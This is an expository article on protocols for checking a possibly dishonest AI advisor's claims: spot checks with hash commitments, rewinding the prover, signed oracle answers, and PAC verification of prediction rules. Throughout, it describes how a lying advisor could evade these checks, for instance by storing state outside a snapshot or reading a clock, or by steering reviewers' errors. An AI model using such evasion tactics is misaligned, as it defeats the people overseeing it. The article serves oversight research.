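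The fingerprint stops Merlin from changing his answers after he sees Arthur's picks. He makes it with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. He hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one string, the fingerprint, is left. When he reveals an entry, he also sends the roughly 14 hashes that connect it to the fingerprint. To change an entry later, he would have to find two texts with the same hash. Step 2 uses a succinct argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which saves Arthur from going through the whole list. Both steps rely on cryptography, so this is an interactive argument, and an advisor that could break the hash function could cheat.

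Borderline cases also weaken the guarantee. A contract with 9,450 approvals should fail, but Merlin needs only 50 false answers to pass it, and 200 checks miss them all about 37 percent of the time. The theorem applies to the pass-mark rule only if such contracts don't occur.

### Doing without cryptography

*How to Avoid Debate* also gives proofs that hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These proofs replace the fingerprint with an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol that lets Arthur check a claim about a list while reading only a few of its entries. It is weaker than an ordinary proof, because Arthur is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the list is far from every list that would make the claim true. Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. If the contract should fail, changing 1 percent of the true answers can't make it pass, so the true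 list is far from every passing list.

Such proofs normally assume that Arthur can look up entries in a list that already exists. Here he must get them from Merlin, who might lie about an answer or change a question. Merlin could replace "Does clause 812 cap the client's liability?" with "Is clause 812 in English?" and truthfully answer yes. Arthur therefore asks the lawyer every revealed question, and has Merlin show with a doubly efficient proof that the rule leads to those questions.

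This is enough if the contract alone determines all the questions. But often one answer determines the next question. If the lawyer says that goods count as delivered when they reach the port, the next question might be whether the insurance clause covers the journey from there. Many sets of early answers are nearly right, and each may lead to different later questions. Merlin could exploit this by waiting until he knows which later entries Arthur wants to see, and then choosing the early answers that suit him best.

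To prevent this, Merlin sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start. A simplified version works for lists with at most one false answer. Merlin sends the sum of the answers and a second sum in which he multiplies each answer by its position. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, the sums are 3 and 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Two different lists with at most one false answer each can differ in at most two places. If they differ in one place, their first sums differ. If they differ in two places and their first sums match, the two differences cancel in the first sum but not in the second, where they have different weights. So at most one such list fits both sums.

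Merlin sends 200 numbers per level to allow for 100 false answers. Arthur then works backwards from the verdict. In each proof of proximity, Merlin shows that the lists fit the checksums and that they lead to the verdict or to the later questions he has revealed. At the first level, the questions depend only on the contract, so a doubly efficient proof is enough. Arthur also asks the lawyer about every entry Merlin reveals.

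The table compares how many questions Arthur asks the oracle. Here d is the number of levels, and the soundness error of the first two protocols is 2^−σ.

| Computation | Sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known at the start | any prover | proportional to σ/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | any prover | roughly proportional to σd/ε |
| Robust, any number of levels | provers with limited computing power | 2/ε for a soundness error of at most 1/2 |
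| Any, with a low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 |

For a soundness error of about one in a million, σ is 20. If ε is 1 percent, σ/ε is 2,000, and three levels raise the figure to 6,000, not counting the constants and logarithmic factors that the theorems leave unspecified. Arthur might therefore save little or nothing on 10,000 judgments, and would need a much longer computation to benefit from the stronger guarantee. His own computing time also grows with the number of false answers the computation can tolerate, which is 100 here.

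### Oracles that answer at any point

The last row of the table is for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The method that turned the list of answers about the eight-clause contract into a polynomial also works for a database. A lawyer can't evaluate the contract's polynomial at a point between clauses, but a trusted server that holds the whole database can evaluate the database's polynomial at a point between entries.

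In this protocol, Merlin again uses cryptography to commit to two polynomials, F and G. G(i) is the ith question, and F(i) is its answer. If he is honest, F(u) equals O(G(u)), the oracle's answer to G(u), for every u, not just for the numbers that stand for questions. After Merlin has proved that these questions and answers lead to the output he claims, Arthur picks a random u, gets F(u) and G(u) from him, and asks the oracle for O(G(u)).

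If even one answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials and can agree at only a limited number of points. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 20, that number is at most 200,000. If Arthur picks a point at random from 2^128 possible values, he misses the lie with probability below 1 in 10^33, apart from the small chance that Merlin breaks the cryptography. The computation doesn't have to be robust to wrong answers, because Arthur will almost certainly detect even one.

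*How to Avoid Debate* describes this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model predicted the lawyer's answers, Arthur could query it at any point. But he would then be checking the contract against the model, and would still have to find out whether its predictions matched the lawyer's answers.

### When one judgment decides the matter

How much these protocols help depends on how much real advice is robust to human mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that much of it should be, because people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistake can reverse doesn't mean much anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that hardly anyone would want to know whether the number of yeses in a survey is odd or even, since a single wrong answer changes that, while a few wrong answers barely change the average.

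The contract is a harder case because the client wants to know whether every clause is right. One bad clause can cost more than the other 9,999 are worth. If Arthur makes 1,375 spot checks, he can conclude only that at most 1 percent of the clauses are bad. An advisor that wanted to harm the client could do so with one bad clause, and as many as 100 could remain after the checks.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against isolated human errors, but the outcome can still depend on a single clause. If Merlin's list contains the answers of 1,001 people for each clause, he can reverse the verdict on one clause with 501 false answers out of about 10 million, or 0.005 percent. At that level of robustness, 2/ε is about 40,000 questions, four times as many as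 Arthur would need to ask one lawyer about every clause.

If Arthur knows which judgments are decisive, he can do better by asking the lawyer about the payment and liability clauses himself and spot-checking only the rest. But he may not know which judgments are decisive. AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point, often near the beginning, where someone decides what the problem means. If Merlin is wrong about which country's law the lawyer would say applies, every later question may be about the wrong law. The theorems on prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows where these points are, which AISI considers unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language.

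Someone also has to write down the procedure. Arthur may be unable to carry out all 10,000 steps, but he needs a description of them and of how to combine the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* reports no experiments, and it leaves open which realistic tasks are robust and what to do when people don't know how to perform the task at all.

### When the lawyer is wrong

All of these guarantees cover only whether Merlin's answers match the lawyer's, not whether they are correct. If the lawyer misreads every clause about liability, an honest Merlin predicts her misreadings, and Arthur accepts the contract with full confidence.

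Robustness allows for some errors by the lawyer, but they reduce how many of Merlin's lies it can also tolerate. Suppose 1 percent of the correct answers can change without affecting the verdict, and the lawyer gets 0.6 percent of them wrong. Merlin's lies can then safely change only another 0.4 percent, so the number of questions Arthur asks, 2/ε, rises from 200 to 500. If the lawyer is wrong about more than 1 percent, the protocol no longer guarantees a correct verdict, however many questions Arthur asks.

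More lawyers help only if they make different mistakes. If five people each err independently on 10 percent of questions, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but this rises to 10 percent if they all err on the same questions. AISI warns that human biases tend to be correlated between judges and over time, and it lists systematic human error as an open problem for debate as well.

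An advisor can make errors in human judgment more common because it chooses what people judge. A lawyer's error rate on ordinary contracts is a poor guide to her error rate on a contract that Merlin drafted, since he can predict her answers and fill the contract with clauses that she will wrongly approve. He can then report her answers truthfully, so a spot check against her judgment finds nothing wrong.

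## Rewinding the prover and signing the answers it cites

Spot checks protect Arthur only if Merlin commits to his list of answers before learning which ones Arthur will check. *How to Avoid Debate* enforces this with cryptography, or with checksums that require Arthur to ask more questions. Two papers from October 2026 give Arthur other tools. The first tool applies when Arthur runs the AI on his own machine, so he can save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

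### What rewinding prevents

Suppose Merlin claims to have three bits, a, b and c, that are all different. This is impossible, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Arthur picks two of the three at random, asks for one and then the other, and accepts if they differ. If Merlin had written the bits down first, at least one of the three pairs would match, and Arthur would catch him at least a third of the time. Because he didn't, he can answer 0 to the first question and 1 to the second and pass every time.

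Now Arthur saves Merlin's state before asking anything. He asks for one bit, restores the saved state, and asks for the other. The restored Merlin can't tell that Arthur has already asked a question. His answer depends only on which bit Arthur names, which is the same as having written all three down in advance. Merlin's chance of passing all 35 runs is less than one in a million.

A second prover who cannot communicate with the first could serve the same purpose, and Guan and colleagues show that the two models can prove exactly the same claims. But the standard two-prover version catches far fewer lies, because Arthur asks the second prover only one of his questions, chosen at random. With 100 questions and a soundness error of 1/3, the bound on the error rises to 99.3 percent, whereas rewinding keeps it at 1/3.

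### The construction

In the contract example, suppose a rule turns the lawyer's answers into a verdict, and the verdict is ε-robust, meaning that changing a fraction ε of her answers cannot reverse it.

1. Merlin predicts the lawyer's answer to every question and writes a transcript of the whole computation based on those answers.
2. He encodes the answers and the transcript with an error-correcting code. This produces a longer string, and the strings for any two different records differ in a constant fraction of their places. Merlin keeps the string and does not send it.
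3. Arthur checks that the string is close to the encoding of a valid record, in which every step follows the rule and the verdict is the one Merlin claims. He uses an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover writes long strings and the verifier reads only a few places in each.
4. Arthur picks about 1.8/ε of the lawyer's questions at random, which is 180 if ε is 1 percent. With Merlin's help, he recovers each question and its predicted answer from the encoded string.
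5. He asks the lawyer those questions and rejects if any of her answers differs from the prediction.

Whenever Arthur reads a place in one of Merlin's strings, he first restores Merlin to the moment just after he fixed that string.

A lying Merlin can fool Arthur in three ways. The string may pass step 3 without being close to a valid record, which happens with probability at most 1/12. Arthur may recover the wrong entries in step 4, again with probability at most 1/12. Or the record may be valid but rest on false predictions, none of which are in the sample. Robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the predictions must be false, so this has probability at most 1/6. The total is at most 1/3, and 13 runs reduce it to less than one in a million.

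The theorem covers any ε-robust computation that someone can write as a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, as long as each question to the oracle is short. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it guarantees the following:

- An honest Merlin always passes, and a lying one passes with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power he has.
- Arthur takes n + m + 1/ε steps and asks the oracle 1/ε questions.
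- An honest Merlin takes n + m + S + 1/ε steps, about as many as the computation itself.

Arthur must first study the circuit, which takes about as long as running it, but he can reuse the result for every later input. He needs no cryptography. Unlike in the earlier protocol that was sound against unlimited provers, the number of questions doesn't grow when one answer determines the next question. Merlin fixes the answers at every level at once, so he can't choose the early ones after seeing Arthur's picks.

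### No memory outside the snapshot

The guarantee holds only if Merlin's answer after a restore cannot depend on anything Arthur did after saving the state. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover has storage that Arthur does not rewind. In the game with three bits, Merlin could write "already answered 0" to a file outside the snapshot, read it after the restore, and answer 1.

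Merlin can also do this without a file if he can read a clock. He answers 0 when little time has passed since the snapshot and 1 when more has passed, and again passes every time. Arthur therefore has to restore or block everything Merlin could use to work out which question he is on, including the clock, the network and any other program that Merlin can influence. The snapshot must also include the source of Merlin's random choices. As with hidden coins, Arthur cannot detect a leak from the answers.

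### The experiments

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task adapted from the 2018 paper on debate. The oracle is an image classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six of its nonzero pixels with 59.4 percent accuracy. Given six pixels and a digit, it outputs whether it predicts that digit. The computation queries the oracle about a digit on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes.

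They ran the protocol on 50 images with a soundness error of 2^−40, about one in a trillion. For some of the sizes, the table compares Arthur's and Merlin's median running times with the median time to compute the vote directly.

| Views in the computation | Questions Arthur asks | Direct computation | Arthur's time | Merlin's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 times as long | 4,809 times as long |
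| 65,536 | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

Arthur becomes faster than direct computation at about seven million views. This comparison favors direct computation, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and looking one up took less than a nanosecond. If each answer took a second, direct computation of the largest case would take more than two years, while Arthur's 80 questions would take 80 seconds.

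Arthur needs so few questions because these votes were lopsided. The median robustness was about 31 percent, so roughly 81 percent of the votes were for the right digit. For a contract whose verdict is only 1 percent robust, Arthur would need 2,828 questions to reach the same soundness error.

Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and list several limitations. They kept only images whose vote was at least 12.5 percent robust at the smallest size. They also drew the views at random, whereas debaters would choose pixels to mislead the judge. Most importantly, Arthur didn't need Merlin for this task, since he could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views himself. He would need Merlin if the computation processed the answers further or used them to choose later questions, but this one did neither. The timings also leave out saving and restoring a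 real model, which Arthur has to do before every query.

A second experiment measured how much time rewinding saves the prover on a computation without an oracle. Flock is a fast system for proving that someone computed many values of a hash function correctly. Flock's prover uses cryptography to commit to its strings. Guan and colleagues removed the commitments and had the verifier rewind the prover instead, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, the prover's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

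Part of that gain comes from accepting a higher chance of error. Flock aims for 128 bits of security because a cheating prover can retry in private until it finds a proof that passes. 40 bits are enough for a rewound prover, which gets one attempt per run while Arthur watches. But anyone can check a Flock proof later, while a rewindable proof convinces only the person who controlled the machine.

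### Why Arthur cannot always check without seeing the data

In the rewindable protocol, Arthur sees every question he puts to the oracle. This is a problem if the questions contain secrets. Suppose an AI has designed a drug molecule for a company, and a prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule binds to its target and is not toxic. The partner could order the laboratory tests itself, but it would need a sample, which would reveal the molecule's structure. Similarly, an employer may want to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which only a physician who reads the worker's medical records can judge.

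Every claim with a short certificate has a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces Arthur without revealing the certificate. The molecule is a kind of certificate, but Arthur cannot check it without the laboratory's answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no protocol can keep the certificate secret for every computation that relies on such answers, even if Arthur does more work than the computation itself takes.

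The proof uses a huge table of random bits. In an example with 100 tests, the table has 100 columns and 2^100 rows, one for each possible molecule, and a 0 means that the molecule passes the test. Merlin claims that some row is all zeros, and his secret is which row. Anyone who knows the row can confirm the claim with 100 questions, but finding it without being told is infeasible, because each row is all zeros with probability only 2^−100.

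About 37 percent of such tables have no all-zero row. Given one of these, a lying Merlin can pick a row r at random and behave exactly as an honest Merlin would if row r were all zeros. Merlin would send the same messages for a second table that differs only in that row r really is all zeros, but Arthur must reject the first table and accept the second. He can tell them apart only by asking about row r, which requires knowing the secret r.

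If Arthur wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each at most 1 percent of the time, he must ask about the secret row at least 94 percent of the time when it is the only all-zero row. Cryptography does not help, as with the contract's 10,000 clauses. The theorem also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which Arthur may learn some facts about the secret but not recover all of it.

Debate doesn't help either. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell it to Arthur. If only one knows it, the same argument applies, with Arthur and the other debater together treated as a single verifier.

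The proof relies on test results being independent random bits, so that one molecule's result can't be inferred from another's. Real chemistry has more structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking some laboratory tests privately, but it shows that any method for doing so has to use something specific about the test or change how the oracle answers.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues change the oracle so that it returns a digital signature on the question and the answer together. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer had used the same idea in 2010 for oracles with random answers.

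For the drug, the protocol works as follows:

1. Merlin has the laboratory run the tests and gets a signed result for each one.
2. He puts the molecule, the questions, the results and the signatures into one record.
3. He proves in zero knowledge that he has a record in which the molecule passes and every signature is valid.

If Merlin sent Arthur the record, Arthur could check it without contacting the laboratory, but he would see the molecule. Step 3 keeps the molecule hidden. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation that doesn't need the oracle, so the usual zero-knowledge methods apply to the record. Chiesa and colleagues use Kilian's succinct argument, so Arthur's work hardly grows with the length of the computation. Arthur contacts the oracle only to get its public key.

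The computation does not have to be robust, so signatures suit the contract in which every clause must be right. If the lawyer objected to one clause out of 10,000, Merlin would have to forge her signature on that clause.

But the lawyer now has to answer all 10,000 questions, not just the ones Arthur checks, and sign every answer. Signatures save only Arthur's time, so they are most useful when the answers already exist, as in a database, or when many people want to check conclusions based on the same answers.

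Arthur also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret, because anyone who steals the key can prove any claim about the oracle. Merlin has to trust the signer with confidential information, since the laboratory sees the molecule and the physician sees the records. For a database or a model, the signer could be tamper-resistant hardware that computes each answer and signs it. A laboratory would also have to confirm that the sample it tested is the molecule named in the question, because the signature covers only the text.

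The theorem assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, but a person may not. If a lawyer rejects a clause on Monday and approves it on Tuesday, Merlin holds two valid signatures and can use the one that suits him. Arthur could prevent this by having her software look up her earlier answer before it signs a new one.

### What Arthur has to rely on

Each way of checking a computation that consults an oracle replaces trust in Merlin's answers with some other assumption.

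| Method | What Arthur relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | one truthful debater | the truthful debater can't find the flaw |
| Spot checks with a fingerprint | a robust computation and a secure hash function | one answer decides the verdict, or Merlin breaks the hash function |
| Rewinding | a robust computation and full control of Merlin's machine | one answer decides the verdict, or Merlin keeps information through a restore |
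| Signed answers | an honest signer and a secure hash function | the signer lies or loses the key, or Merlin breaks the hash function |

Arthur can use signatures wherever the AI runs, but rewinding requires control of the machines it runs on. A developer that trains a model on its own machines can rewind it as often as it likes, while a customer who consults the model over the internet would have to rely on the developer, or on trusted hardware, to rewind it properly.

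### Cryptographic assumptions at the end of 2026

Guan and colleagues cite recent discoveries by AI systems as a reason to avoid cryptographic assumptions. One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on at most three variables, can all be true at once. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

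OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions exactly in less than exponential time. A group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams is studying the proof, which has a version in Lean. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped formulate the hypothesis. Neither company's algorithm is fast in practice. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result broke any encryption, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident it did not.

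Two days after the announcement, researchers in Bochum released an algorithm that builds on the refutation and attacks elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic. For a curve over a b-bit prime field, its expected running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), whereas the best earlier general methods took exponential time. The improvement grows very slowly with b. For P-256, a common standard with b = 256, the exponent is about 152 times an unknown constant, if the logarithm is base 2. The older methods take about 2^128 steps, so the formula alone does not show whether the new algorithm is faster at that size. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that nobody has published a concrete cost for P-256 or publicly recovered a private key.

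thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

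Arthur therefore can't judge an assumption by reading the published attacks. At least two companies have models that found attacks missing from the public literature, and he might be consulting such a model.

The newer standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, have held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic state that their findings do not affect those chosen by NIST, the US standards agency. Some of these standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind two of the standards. As thezvi quotes the company, the algorithm beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, but it lowers Anthropic's long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure. Three companion papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

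For signed oracles, Chiesa and colleagues assume only a hash function for which nobody can find two texts with the same hash. They can build the signatures from such a function too, so signed oracles need neither elliptic curves nor lattices. The results on elliptic curves and lattices do not give a way to find two such texts. NIST's new standards also include a signature scheme built from hash functions.

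An advisor that already knew how to break the hash function could convince Arthur of false claims. A break discovered later would not expose the molecule or the medical records, because the proof's privacy does not depend on the hash function. Even someone with unlimited computing power who studied Arthur's record of the conversation would learn almost nothing beyond the fact that the claim was true.

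## Checking a prediction rule supplied by the advisor

An advisor can also give Arthur a rule for future cases, such as a classifier that uses a blood test to predict whether a patient has a disease. Arthur has access to the graph or contract when he checks a claim about it, but most of the patients this rule will diagnose have not come to the clinic yet, so he can only draw a random sample from the same population.

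### What a test on new patients shows

Suppose Merlin supplies a rule, and Arthur then tests it on randomly chosen patients whose diagnoses he knows. With 738 patients, he can estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however complicated the rule is and however Merlin found it.

Suppose Merlin's rule has an error rate of about 15 percent. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a rule could be very good or very poor compared with others of its kind. If the disease is hard to detect, perhaps no rule does better. But Merlin may have found a rule with an error rate of 3 percent and withheld it. To exclude this possibility, Arthur needs to know the lowest error rate of any rule in some class.

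If he knew the class contained a perfect rule, the test would be enough, because he could reject any rule whose error rate was not close to zero. Otherwise, he could badly misjudge the lowest error rate in the class from a small sample. The VC dimension of a class, d, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Suppose d is 10,000 and coin tosses decide the diagnoses, so every rule is wrong half the time. On a suitable sample of 10,000 patients, some rule in the class still matches every diagnosis, so the lowest error rate seems to be zero.

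Arthur needs on the order of d/ε² patients to find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the lowest. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, that is about a million patients, ignoring constant factors.

### The definition of PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether Merlin can help Arthur do this with fewer patients. They call their framework PAC verification, after Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" learning. It has four ingredients:

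- a population D, from which Arthur and Merlin can each draw random cases with their correct labels
- a class H of rules
- an accuracy parameter ε
- a confidence parameter δ

The error rate L(h) is the probability that rule h gives the wrong label for a random case from D, and L(H) is the lowest error rate in the class. After exchanging messages with Merlin, Arthur either outputs a rule or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions for every population:

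- Completeness: if Merlin is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ, Arthur outputs a rule with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever Merlin does, and however much computing power he has, Arthur outputs a rule with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

A weaker version replaces L(H) with 2L(H), so Arthur may accept a rule with twice the lowest error rate. Both versions require an honest Merlin to work in polynomial time, as in the doubly efficient proofs for circuits.

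PAC verification checks the rule Merlin ends up with rather than how he found it. A proof that he ran his training program correctly would not be enough because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, he could have used biased data or the program could have produced a poor rule.

### A certificate for a cut-off rule

The simplest example is the class of rules that label a patient ill if a blood reading is at or above some cut-off. Suppose the best cut-off is 50 and its error rate is 16 percent. Of all patients, 12 percent are ill but have readings below 50, and 4 percent are healthy but have readings of 50 or more.

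Merlin wants to prove that no cut-off does much better. He first finds a reading, say 42, such that 8 percent of all patients are ill and read below it. The other 4 percent whom the rule misses read between 42 and 50. At least 4 percent of all patients must be healthy and read in that same range, because otherwise a cut-off of 42 would make fewer mistakes than 50. Merlin can therefore find a second reading, say 45, such that 8 percent of all patients are healthy and read 45 or more. The protocol then has three steps:

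1. Merlin sends Arthur the cut-off of 50, the readings 42 and 45, and the figure of 8 percent.
2. Arthur draws random patients and checks that about 8 percent are ill with a reading below 42, and about 8 percent are healthy with a reading of 45 or more.
3. He estimates the error rate of Merlin's rule and accepts if it is at most about 16 percent, twice the figure Merlin sent.

Any cut-off below 42 wrongly flags every healthy patient whose reading is 45 or more, and any cut-off of 42 or above misses every ill patient whose reading is below 42. So every cut-off is wrong for at least 8 percent of patients, and the error rate of Merlin's rule is at most about twice that of the best cut-off.

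Arthur can't conclude that 50 is the best cut-off. In a different population, the only ill patients might be the 8 percent whose readings are below 42. A rule that flagged nobody would then have an error rate of 8 percent, but Merlin could get Arthur to accept a cut-off of 45, which would have an error rate of 16 percent.

### A separate cut-off for each clinic

For a single cut-off, Arthur needs about as many patients to check the certificate as to find a good cut-off himself. Merlin helps when there are many cut-offs, for example one for each of d = 10,000 clinics. He sends a certificate for every clinic, and together these are a claim about how patients divide into 20,001 groups, two for each clinic and one for everyone else.

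Arthur can avoid measuring every group by using an identity test, which checks whether a sample fits a stated distribution. Suppose Merlin claims that 10,000 groups are equally common. A sample of 2,000 patients would miss most groups, but it contains about 2 million pairs of patients, and if Merlin is right, about 200 of those pairs should share a group. If half the groups were really 1.5 times as common as Merlin claimed and the rest 0.5 times as common, about 250 pairs would share a group. The number of patients needed for such a test grows with the square root of the number of groups.

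Goldwasser and colleagues use this to verify d cut-offs, which takes on the order of √d·log d/ε⁶ patients. Without Merlin, Arthur would need at least on the order of d/log d patients, even if he accepted twice the lowest error rate. Because 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1, Merlin's help reduces the number of patients Arthur needs only when d is very large. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better test could reduce this factor to 1/ε². Their protocol also requires an honest Merlin to use on the order of d³ patients, far more than he would need to find a good rule.

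### Where verification saves little

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that Arthur needs at least on the order of √d/ε² cases for every class of VC dimension d, even if Merlin knows the whole population. In the proof, Arthur has to distinguish labels set by fair coin tosses from labels that some rule in the class can predict slightly better than chance. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, Merlin's help can reduce the number of cases from a million to about ten thousand, again leaving out constants, but no further.

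For some classes of rules, checking Merlin's rule takes almost as many patients as learning one without him. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with 2d² possible cases, in which every rule calls exactly half the cases ill and half healthy. Suppose that everyone is ill and that only half of the possible cases ever occur. The best rule says "healthy" only for cases that never occur. If Arthur draws far fewer than d patients, he will probably not see the same case twice, so his sample looks as if all 2d² cases were equally common, and Merlin can behave as if they were. Arthur may then accept the same rule for two different populations, even though no single rule is good for both.

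Arthur therefore needs at least on the order of d patients, while learning without Merlin takes at most about log d times as many. This result assumes that Arthur may accept only rules from the class. If he could also accept the rule "everyone is ill", he could check it with a small sample.

### Labels that Arthur cannot get

Merlin can also help by getting data that Arthur can't. Suppose each case consists of n yes-or-no attributes. Any rule can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses among certain attributes is odd or even. The weights are called Fourier coefficients. For many useful rules, such as small decision trees, a few terms with large weights approximate the rule well.

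Arthur can estimate any one weight from random cases, but there are 2^n weights. Theorists believe no efficient method can find the large ones from random cases alone when the labels are noisy. By running experiments, Merlin might be able to get labels for cases he chooses, which would let him find the large weights efficiently.

In the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, Arthur runs the search himself and asks Merlin for the labels it needs. Some of the cases he asks about come from his own random sample, so he already knows their labels, but Merlin can't tell which ones. If Merlin gives enough false labels to hide a weight of size τ, Arthur catches him with probability at least τ/4n in each round, where n is the number of attributes. With 100 attributes and τ = 0.1, this is 1 in 4,000, so Arthur needs thousands of rounds, though he can run them all at once. The search gives Arthur a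 list of parities that should include every one with a large weight. He then estimates their weights from his own sample, so an extra parity on the list does no harm.

The proof assumes that every combination of attributes is equally common, which is not true of patients. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols and applies them to other classes of rules with yes-or-no inputs.

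### Later protocols

Mutreja and Shafer also extended the protocol for cut-offs to rules that call a patient ill if the reading falls in any of d ranges, and they tightened the guarantee from twice the lowest error rate to within ε of the lowest. Arthur needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 patients. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced this to √d/ε², which matches the lower bound. In their approach, Merlin sends a complete description of the population. Arthur checks only that every rule in the class has about the same error rate on the description as in reality, then uses the description to compare the rules.

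They also consider rules that use several readings at once and call a patient ill if the readings fall in any of k separate boxes. The number of patients grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. With two readings, and ignoring the other factors, this is less than k only when k exceeds about 10^24, so for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Many training methods used in practice have not been proven to find a nearly optimal rule. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version of PAC verification in which Merlin's rule only has to perform about as well as a specified algorithm does on average. They apply it to algorithms that learn by asking for statistics about the population, such as the share of patients over 60 who are ill.

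*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how to check such an algorithm without a conversation. Merlin publishes his rule with the algorithm's questions and the answers it received. Arthur reruns the algorithm with those answers to confirm that it asks the same questions and produces the same rule. He then checks all the answers on his own data. He needs much less data than Merlin because the questions are already fixed. Merlin had to choose each question in light of earlier answers, which can lead an algorithm to fit the quirks of its sample. Arthur can estimate the answer to one fixed question to within 5 percentage points with data from 738 patients, and the answers to 10,000 fixed questions with data from 2,580.

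The table shows how the number of cases grows, ignoring constant factors. The third row is for a fixed accuracy, and in the last row τ is the accuracy of each answer.

| What Merlin supplies | Cases needed to learn | Cases needed to verify |
|---|---|---|
| d cut-offs with at most about twice the lowest error rate | at least d/log d | √d·log d/ε⁶ |
| d ranges with an error rate within ε of the lowest | d/ε² | √d/ε² |
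| A rule from the hard class | at most d·log d | at least d |
| The result of k successive questions | √k/τ², up to logarithmic factors | log k/τ² |

These certificates reduce the data Arthur needs but not his computing time, because he has to rerun the algorithm. If the algorithm uses randomness, the certificate also requires a hash function that behaves like a random one, so it gives the guarantee of an interactive argument.

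The same approach has been applied to other claims about data. According to Ngo and Kim, research since 2018 has produced doubly efficient proofs for properties of distributions, which need not involve a prediction rule. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) covers claims about how much each training example influenced a model. Arthur reduces his own work from the order of 1/ε³ evaluations to about 1/ε² by spot-checking Merlin's calculations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) counts draws of cases separately from evaluations of a function on them.

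### Failures in rare cases

PAC verification is sound against every prover and for every population, but it guarantees only the rule's average performance over patients, so Merlin may be able to choose which patients the rule fails.

Suppose the 10,000 clinics are equally large and ε is 1 percent. Merlin finds the best cut-offs, then raises those at 100 clinics so high that the rule never flags anyone there and every ill patient goes undiagnosed. These clinics have 1 percent of the patients, so the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point, and the rule still meets the standard.

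Merlin could not target particular clinics if the rule were a single cut-off for everyone. A more flexible class lets him place the failures more precisely. With enough flexibility, he could make the rule fail only for patients with a condition that affects one person in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 patients would include such a person less than 10 percent of the time, and one wrong diagnosis would not lead Arthur to reject the rule. If Arthur set ε to 1 in 100,000 to prevent this, 1/ε² alone would be 10 billion.

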